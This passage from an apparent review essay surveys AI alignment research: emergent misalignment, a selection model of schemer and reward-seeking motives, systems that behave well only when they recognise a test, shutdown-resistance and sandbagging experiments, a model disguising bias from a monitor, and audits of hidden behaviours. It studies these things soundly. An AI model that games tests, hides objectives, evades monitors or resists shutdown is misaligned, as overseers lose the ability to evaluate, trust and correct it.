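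Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that flawed code implies harmful intent only when users didn't ask for the flaws. If so, the outputs alone are not enough to predict what values a model will learn from them.

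Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding an instruction to be malicious to the insecure code examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

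Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. This explanation covers more cases than one based on malice. They also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and the same instruction to be malicious reduced it. Training a model on specially prepared documents beforehand can have a similar protective effect. In O'Brien, Young and colleagues' *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model trained to give risky advice misbehaved on other subjects at a rate of 0.17 if it had first trained on such documents, and 0.41 if it hadn't.

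A stated reason may restrict bad behavior to certain situations without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like requests for teaching materials. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The effect depends on the model, and was only 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 may have learned something closer to "behave badly when someone mentions a class" than to "help teachers".

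### Which motives survive training

These experiments compare motives that the researchers had chosen in advance. Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model is meant to predict which motives might arise in more capable AI systems. It treats training as selection among the many internal patterns that produce an AI system's behavior. Some of these patterns are motives, and a motive gains influence when it leads to actions that training rewards.

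Suppose a system that writes code has two motives, to solve the user's problem and to pass the automatic tests. Some of the tests are faulty, so the second motive earns slightly more reward. If the odds that the second motive controls the system's behavior start at 1 to 99, and each round of training multiplies them by 1.1, that motive is more likely than not to be in control after 50 rounds. But if a third motive earns exactly as much reward as the second, training never changes the odds between those two.

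Mallen's Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could all earn about the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. Schemers have a different long-term goal and seek high reward so that they will be deployed, or put to use, where they can pursue it. The third family consists of mixtures of narrower drives that together earn high reward.

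| Motive | Why it earns high reward in training | What it might do later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward is its goal | Whatever earns reward, including misbehavior that developers openly reward as a test |
| Influence over the deployed system | Training keeps motives that earn reward | Give up reward if earning it would lead developers to remove the motive |
| A long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible | High reward leads to deployment | Try to gain power when it expects to succeed |
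| A mixture of drives, such as passing tests and pleasing graders | Each drive earns reward in some tasks | Depends on the drives, but possibly much the same as in training |

Even the motive "get reward" can mean different things. One fitness-seeker might care about the total reward for a task, and another about the return on its current action, which is

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

If the only reward comes at the end of the task and there is no discounting, the two behave identically. If rewards also arrive along the way and the discount factor γ is 0.8, the first will wait two steps for a reward of 4, while the second will take a reward of 3 now, because the later reward is worth only 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 to it. Mallen thinks the second might be less dangerous, because an AI system could hardly seize power with a single action.

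When different motives earn the same reward, predicting which one training will produce depends on what else training favors. Wanting reward is a simple goal that applies to every task, and so is a long-term goal. A schemer also has to work out that reward serves its goal, and training might remove this extra step because it never improves the result. But there are far more possible long-term goals that lead to scheming than versions of wanting reward. This difference in number is weak evidence on its own, because it matters only if we know how likely training is to produce each goal.

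### Objections to the selection model

The most important objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI system might think about its own goals and revise them, and many systems working together might pass on ideas as people do in a culture. Mallen accepts this objection and says reflection might even be the main source of an AI system's motives. Human motives support the point, since evolution selected people's basic drives but doesn't explain why someone becomes a vegetarian after reading a book about farming.

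The order of events in training can matter too. If a system tries to cheat early on and training penalizes it, the system may never try a subtler way of cheating that would have earned more reward. Current systems also finish training without discovering every action that would have been rewarded, so the motives that remain are not always the ones that would earn the most reward. The experiments with documents suggest that when several motives would earn equal reward, what a system learned earlier can determine which one it ends up with.

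The model is also so flexible that some collection of motives fits any behavior, because Mallen allows a motive to be as narrow as doing one particular thing in one particular situation. The reward function that rewarded Clara for whatever she tended to do had the same defect. Mallen considers this flexibility useful because it lets the model describe both simple habits and long-term plans. But because the model can fit any behavior, it makes predictions only when someone proposes particular motives and compares the rewards they would earn.

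Used that way, it predicts that when the scoring is faulty, training will favor motives that exploit the faults over the ones the developers intended. It also predicts that a wider variety of training tasks will favor general motives over mixtures of narrow drives, because a narrow drive doesn't help in tasks it doesn't fit. Finally, it predicts that if developers catch a system seeking reward and train it until the signs disappear, they may end up with a system that wants influence or has a long-term goal. Either motive would have led the system to avoid the behavior that revealed the reward-seeking.

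## Judging an AI system's values from what it does

A developer who doesn't know which motives training has produced can still study the finished system. But nobody usually knows the system's actual values, so it is hard to tell how well any method of inferring them works. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) avoided this problem by assigning characters to language models and then trying to recover each character from what the model did.

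### One model playing 36 characters

Starace and Soule's agents, all run on the language model Llama 3.1-8B, explored a text-based dungeon of 100 rooms. Each agent had one of four goals (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each outlook combines an attitude to others (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). Starace and Soule call the goals "motivations" and the outlooks "belief systems", although an outlook is closer to a set of values than to beliefs about facts.

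The researchers trained neural networks on most of 10,338 games, which contained about 1.2 million action sequences, and tested them on the rest. The networks identified the goal 98 to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network identified the outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Starace and Soule also measure how much information the guesses contain:

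I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

Here Y is the true label, Ŷ is the network's guess, H(Y) is the uncertainty before seeing the guess, and H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally common goals takes 2 bits, and the guesses supplied 1.95. Identifying one of nine outlooks takes 3.17 bits, and the guesses supplied 0.52, slightly less than an observer would learn by ruling out three of the nine. A better network might extract more from the same games, so the behavior reveals at least 0.52 bits about the outlook.

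Evil outlooks were easier to recognize (43% average accuracy) than good ones (31%). Starace and Soule explain that betraying or robbing someone points to an evil outlook, while helping someone might be motivated by compassion, respect for rules or a wish to keep things in balance.

Agents with opposite outlooks sometimes did much the same thing. When an officer offered a Lawful Good agent power in return for helping with a corrupt scheme, the agent exposed him, saying the scheme was unjust and could harm innocent people. When a prison warden offered a Chaotic Evil agent power over helpless prisoners, that agent reported him too. It said the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent and might need a quick response, which fitted its goal of speed. An observer who saw only the two reports would have no reason to think one agent was evil.

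Some of the networks' errors may have occurred because the instruction to be evil had little effect, rather than because good behavior hid an evil outlook. Starace and Soule say that protective acts by evil characters are widespread in their data and probably come from Llama's safety training. They kept only games in which the agent mostly acted in character, but their scoring system rated the report to the authorities as highly typical of a Chaotic Evil agent.

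Having one model role-play agents in a game can show how much of their instructions an observer can infer from their behavior. In this game, goals were much easier to infer than outlooks. This may be partly due to the game's design, since an agent that wants wealth should pick up a heavy golden idol and one that wants speed should leave it. But the game also contained many moral dilemmas. Increasing the share of rooms that tested an agent's values from 30% to 81%, and adding the agents' own questions to the data, raised the accuracy of a simpler network only from 19% to 23%.

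The experiment can't show how well an observer could recover values a system acquired in training, or values it was trying to hide. When Starace and Soule applied their networks to games in which three other language models played the same characters, accuracy fell to 59–64% for goals and 11–22% for outlooks. For the largest of these models, the outlook network labeled 99% of the games Lawful Good. A company that trained a monitor on one AI system and used it on another could make the same kind of error without noticing.

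### Passing the same tests with different objectives

The dungeon agents had no reason to mislead anyone. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that can tell when they are being evaluated. Let h be everything that has happened in an interaction so far, and let z be any sign of whether the interaction is a test. A system with objective θ takes action a with probability π_θ(a | h, z). The argument rests on three assumptions.

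1. The tests cover only a finite set of situations.
2. The system can respond to signs that it is being tested.
3. At least two possible objectives lead to the same behavior in every tested situation but to different behavior elsewhere.

If two objectives would lead an AI system to behave the same way in every test, each possible test result has the same probability under both. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the results which objective the system has, just as someone who has watched a thousand honest sales can't tell whether the seller acts from duty or self-interest.

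The third assumption already includes most of the conclusion, and the proof would work even for a system that couldn't recognize a test. But the ability to recognize tests makes the third assumption more plausible. It also explains why more tests of the same kind may not help, just as more inspections won't catch a shopkeeper who can spot the inspectors.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge always had blue guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in normal use. One agent always kept to the safe path, while another took a shortcut through the lava when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 tests each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In normal use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

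Relaxing the first assumption means testing more situations. A tester who removed the guardrails would have caught the second agent but might not have learned its motive, because an agent that needed the guardrails to find its way would also fail without them. Nobody can test a language model in every situation, but each new kind of test can rule out some objectives.

The second assumption would fail for a system too simple to respond to its context, but language models respond to context easily. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "REFUSE" when its instructions said that it was being evaluated and "COMPLY" when they said it was in use. It was right every time with the wording used in training. When he reworded the instructions, it was right in 16% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped giving either label. It had apparently learned to recognize particular phrases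 rather than the idea of being tested.

Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognize. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how much behavior can then differ:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between how likely any kind of action is in tests and in use. I is how much information the system's observations give about whether it is being tested, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). If I is 0.02, V is at most 0.2, so a system that never cheats in tests can cheat at most 20% of the time in use. If the system can always tell when it is being tested, I is about 0.69 and the formula sets no limit. If I is zero, the system behaves the same way on average in both settings, and the remaining problem is estimating its behavior from a limited number of tests. A thousand tests would still have a 99% chance of missing something that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

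The third assumption would fail if evaluators had good reason to rule out objectives that produce good behavior only in tests. One possible reason is that training rarely produces such objectives because they are more complicated. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 ordinary training examples were enough to make his model switch between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY". But he chose those examples to produce the switch, so they show that training can have this result but don't show that it often does.

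### Why Gemini avoided a shutdown

Even when a system does something alarming, its motive may be unclear. Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotage a mechanism for shutting them down, which could mean that they want to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined whether ambiguous instructions could explain the behavior instead.

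Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time and submitting all the answers at the end. On its third request, a message warned Gemini that requesting another problem would shut it down, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers counted Gemini as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, so even an attempt to save its work counted as resistance. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

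| What Gemini was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one was announced | 84% |
| That allowing a shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

If a model resisted shutdown to survive, it should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped, whereas if it resisted to finish its task, it should have stopped once the instructions gave the shutdown priority or the task was done. Gemini's behavior fit the second motive, as did that of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs of each of the last three versions of the experiment. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs with the clearest instructions, so its true rate of resistance under those instructions is probably below 0.3%.

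Palisade found that clarifying its instructions reduced models' resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports Palisade's later experiments, which included more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which sets out a model's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

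Gemini may also not have believed the threat. In 89% of the cases where it resisted despite instructions to allow a shutdown, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that Gemini might have a mild preference for survival. They conclude only that this experiment is poor evidence for one, because small changes in the instructions have such large effects.

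A commenter on their report objected to blaming unclear instructions. The commenter argued that Gemini had worked out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, and that the clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning. A more capable system might reason the same way about many other tasks, including ones where nobody had thought to give a clear instruction. Someone replied that the results can be explained by Gemini avoiding shutdown for the sake of a particular task, without assuming a general tendency toward self-preservation.

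Both sides can accept that Gemini was trying to finish the math problems. They disagree about how worrying that is, which depends on how future systems will behave when their instructions don't cover a situation.

### Changing one reason at a time

Changing the instructions can also affect more than one motive. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya gave models an arithmetic test and a file that said a score above 50% would prevent their deployment and lead to training that removed some of their abilities. DeepSeek R1 could get nearly every question right, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. o3 did so in 31.6%.

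This looked like self-preservation, but the instructions also said the testers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed. R1's reasoning often treated that as a request for a low score. After the researchers clarified what they wanted, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3.

Gerson and Aditya conclude that the models had only been confused. That is probably most of the explanation, but the new versions also made the threat easier to ignore. In the version that brought R1 down to 4.2%, the threat appeared in a list of past edits at the bottom of the file, with a note that the section had been removed so that models wouldn't see it. So R1 might have both understood the request better and paid less attention to the threat.

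Aditya and Gerson's *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a case where several motives seem to have worked together. The researchers asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. In the company's files, Kimi found a legal review saying that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs, and never did so when the review contained nothing troubling.

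Removing the ethical content reduced disclosure to 35%. Removing either legal concerns or concerns about investors reduced it by only about 10 percentage points. Removing several reasons together reduced it to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it reduced disclosure from 18% to 13% after the researchers had removed several other reasons. If several reasons are each enough to produce an action, removing one may change nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately could wrongly conclude that a reason doesn't matter.

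How often Kimi disclosed its concerns also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model motivated only by ethics would presumably have warned a regulator at least as often as the board. Aditya and Gerson think these rates differed partly because of the recipient's financial stake in the company.

Kimi explained its behavior differently. It mentioned many reasons, and ethics wasn't the most frequent, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. Kimi sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it behaved almost the same way in those runs as in the others. This is some evidence that it wasn't behaving that way because it thought it was being tested, though it might have recognized the test in the other runs without saying so.

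### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

These experiments assume that a language model has motives. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this assumption can be a problem. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive, which means knowing that the model believed one thing and was trying to make someone believe another.

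Like Dennett, Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. We can often work out what an agent believes, wants or does if we know the other two. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its behavior. With a language model, we may know neither what it believes nor what it wants. This is the same problem as with Eva and Frank's umbrellas, except that we lack the background knowledge people have about one another.

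A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it rarely said otherwise in response to ordinary questions. They think its belief about itself had changed, so it would be a mistake to call its answer a lie. But when a prompt made Gemini a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House and hiding a security breach from the president, it seemed to be writing fiction. It described the agent's posture and voice, and when told to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again.

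Behavior that reliably misleads someone may not be planned. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to get around the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing about some people more harshly. Telling the model that the monitor was off could help separate these explanations, because a model trying to get around the monitor would then have less reason to disguise what it was doing.

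A person's actions can contradict what she says, as when she claims not to be hungry and then eats two dinners. A chatbot that only writes text may contradict itself without giving any sign of which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore think systems that use tools and carry out tasks may be easier to interpret.

How much the ambiguity about motives matters depends on the question. The rule "finish the task unless told otherwise" predicts how Gemini responds to a shutdown, whether or not Gemini wants anything. But calling a model a liar is a claim about what it believes and intends, and predicting its answers may not be enough to support that claim.

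### Looking inside the system

Santos-Grueiro suggests adding a system's internal activity to the evidence, since two objectives that produce the same answers in every test might still involve different computations. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested several ways of investigating a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

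Sheshadri and colleagues tested which tools work on a wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

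| Extra tool | Hidden behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The model writes what a user might say, in varied conversations | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't look inside the model. Trying to make models more honest backfired because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

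Tools that use internal activity did better on some models. On models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. One group of these models was skeptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. Two of the tools that don't use internal activity did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

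The internal tools made the investigator slightly worse on average on models with stronger training against confessing. If those models had also learned their behavior from example conversations, no tool of any kind raised the investigator's success rate by more than about 2 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the investigator is sometimes at fault. In one case, an internal tool pointed to programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

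Finding a hidden behavior also doesn't reveal the motive. A model might criticize AI regulation because it favors free markets, or because it wants fewer restrictions on AI systems like itself. The models in this study learned their behaviors through narrow training, so they may not have had any such reason.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) questions whether one of the newer tools for examining a model's internals can provide reasons. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses two copies of a model. The first turns a piece of internal activity, a list of numbers, into a short English description. The second turns the description back into a list of numbers, and training reduces the squared distance between the two lists. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions aren't insightful at first but become more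 informative as training continues. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in internal activity.

The method has already helped Anthropic's researchers find faulty training data. Its descriptions of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

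Šekrst and Geld object that a description only has to contain enough information to reconstruct the activity, which it can do without being true. If the same activity occurs whenever a prompt looks artificial, "the model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt looks artificial" might work equally well as descriptions. When Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic, the signs of test awareness changed as they expected, but both descriptions predict that result.

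This is a strong objection to the claim that the tool detects a model's beliefs. It matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can distinguish tests from normal use, since Santos-Grueiro's argument applies whichever cue the model responds to. An evaluator who needs to know which description is right could try a natural-looking prompt that announces a test and an artificial-looking one from a real customer.
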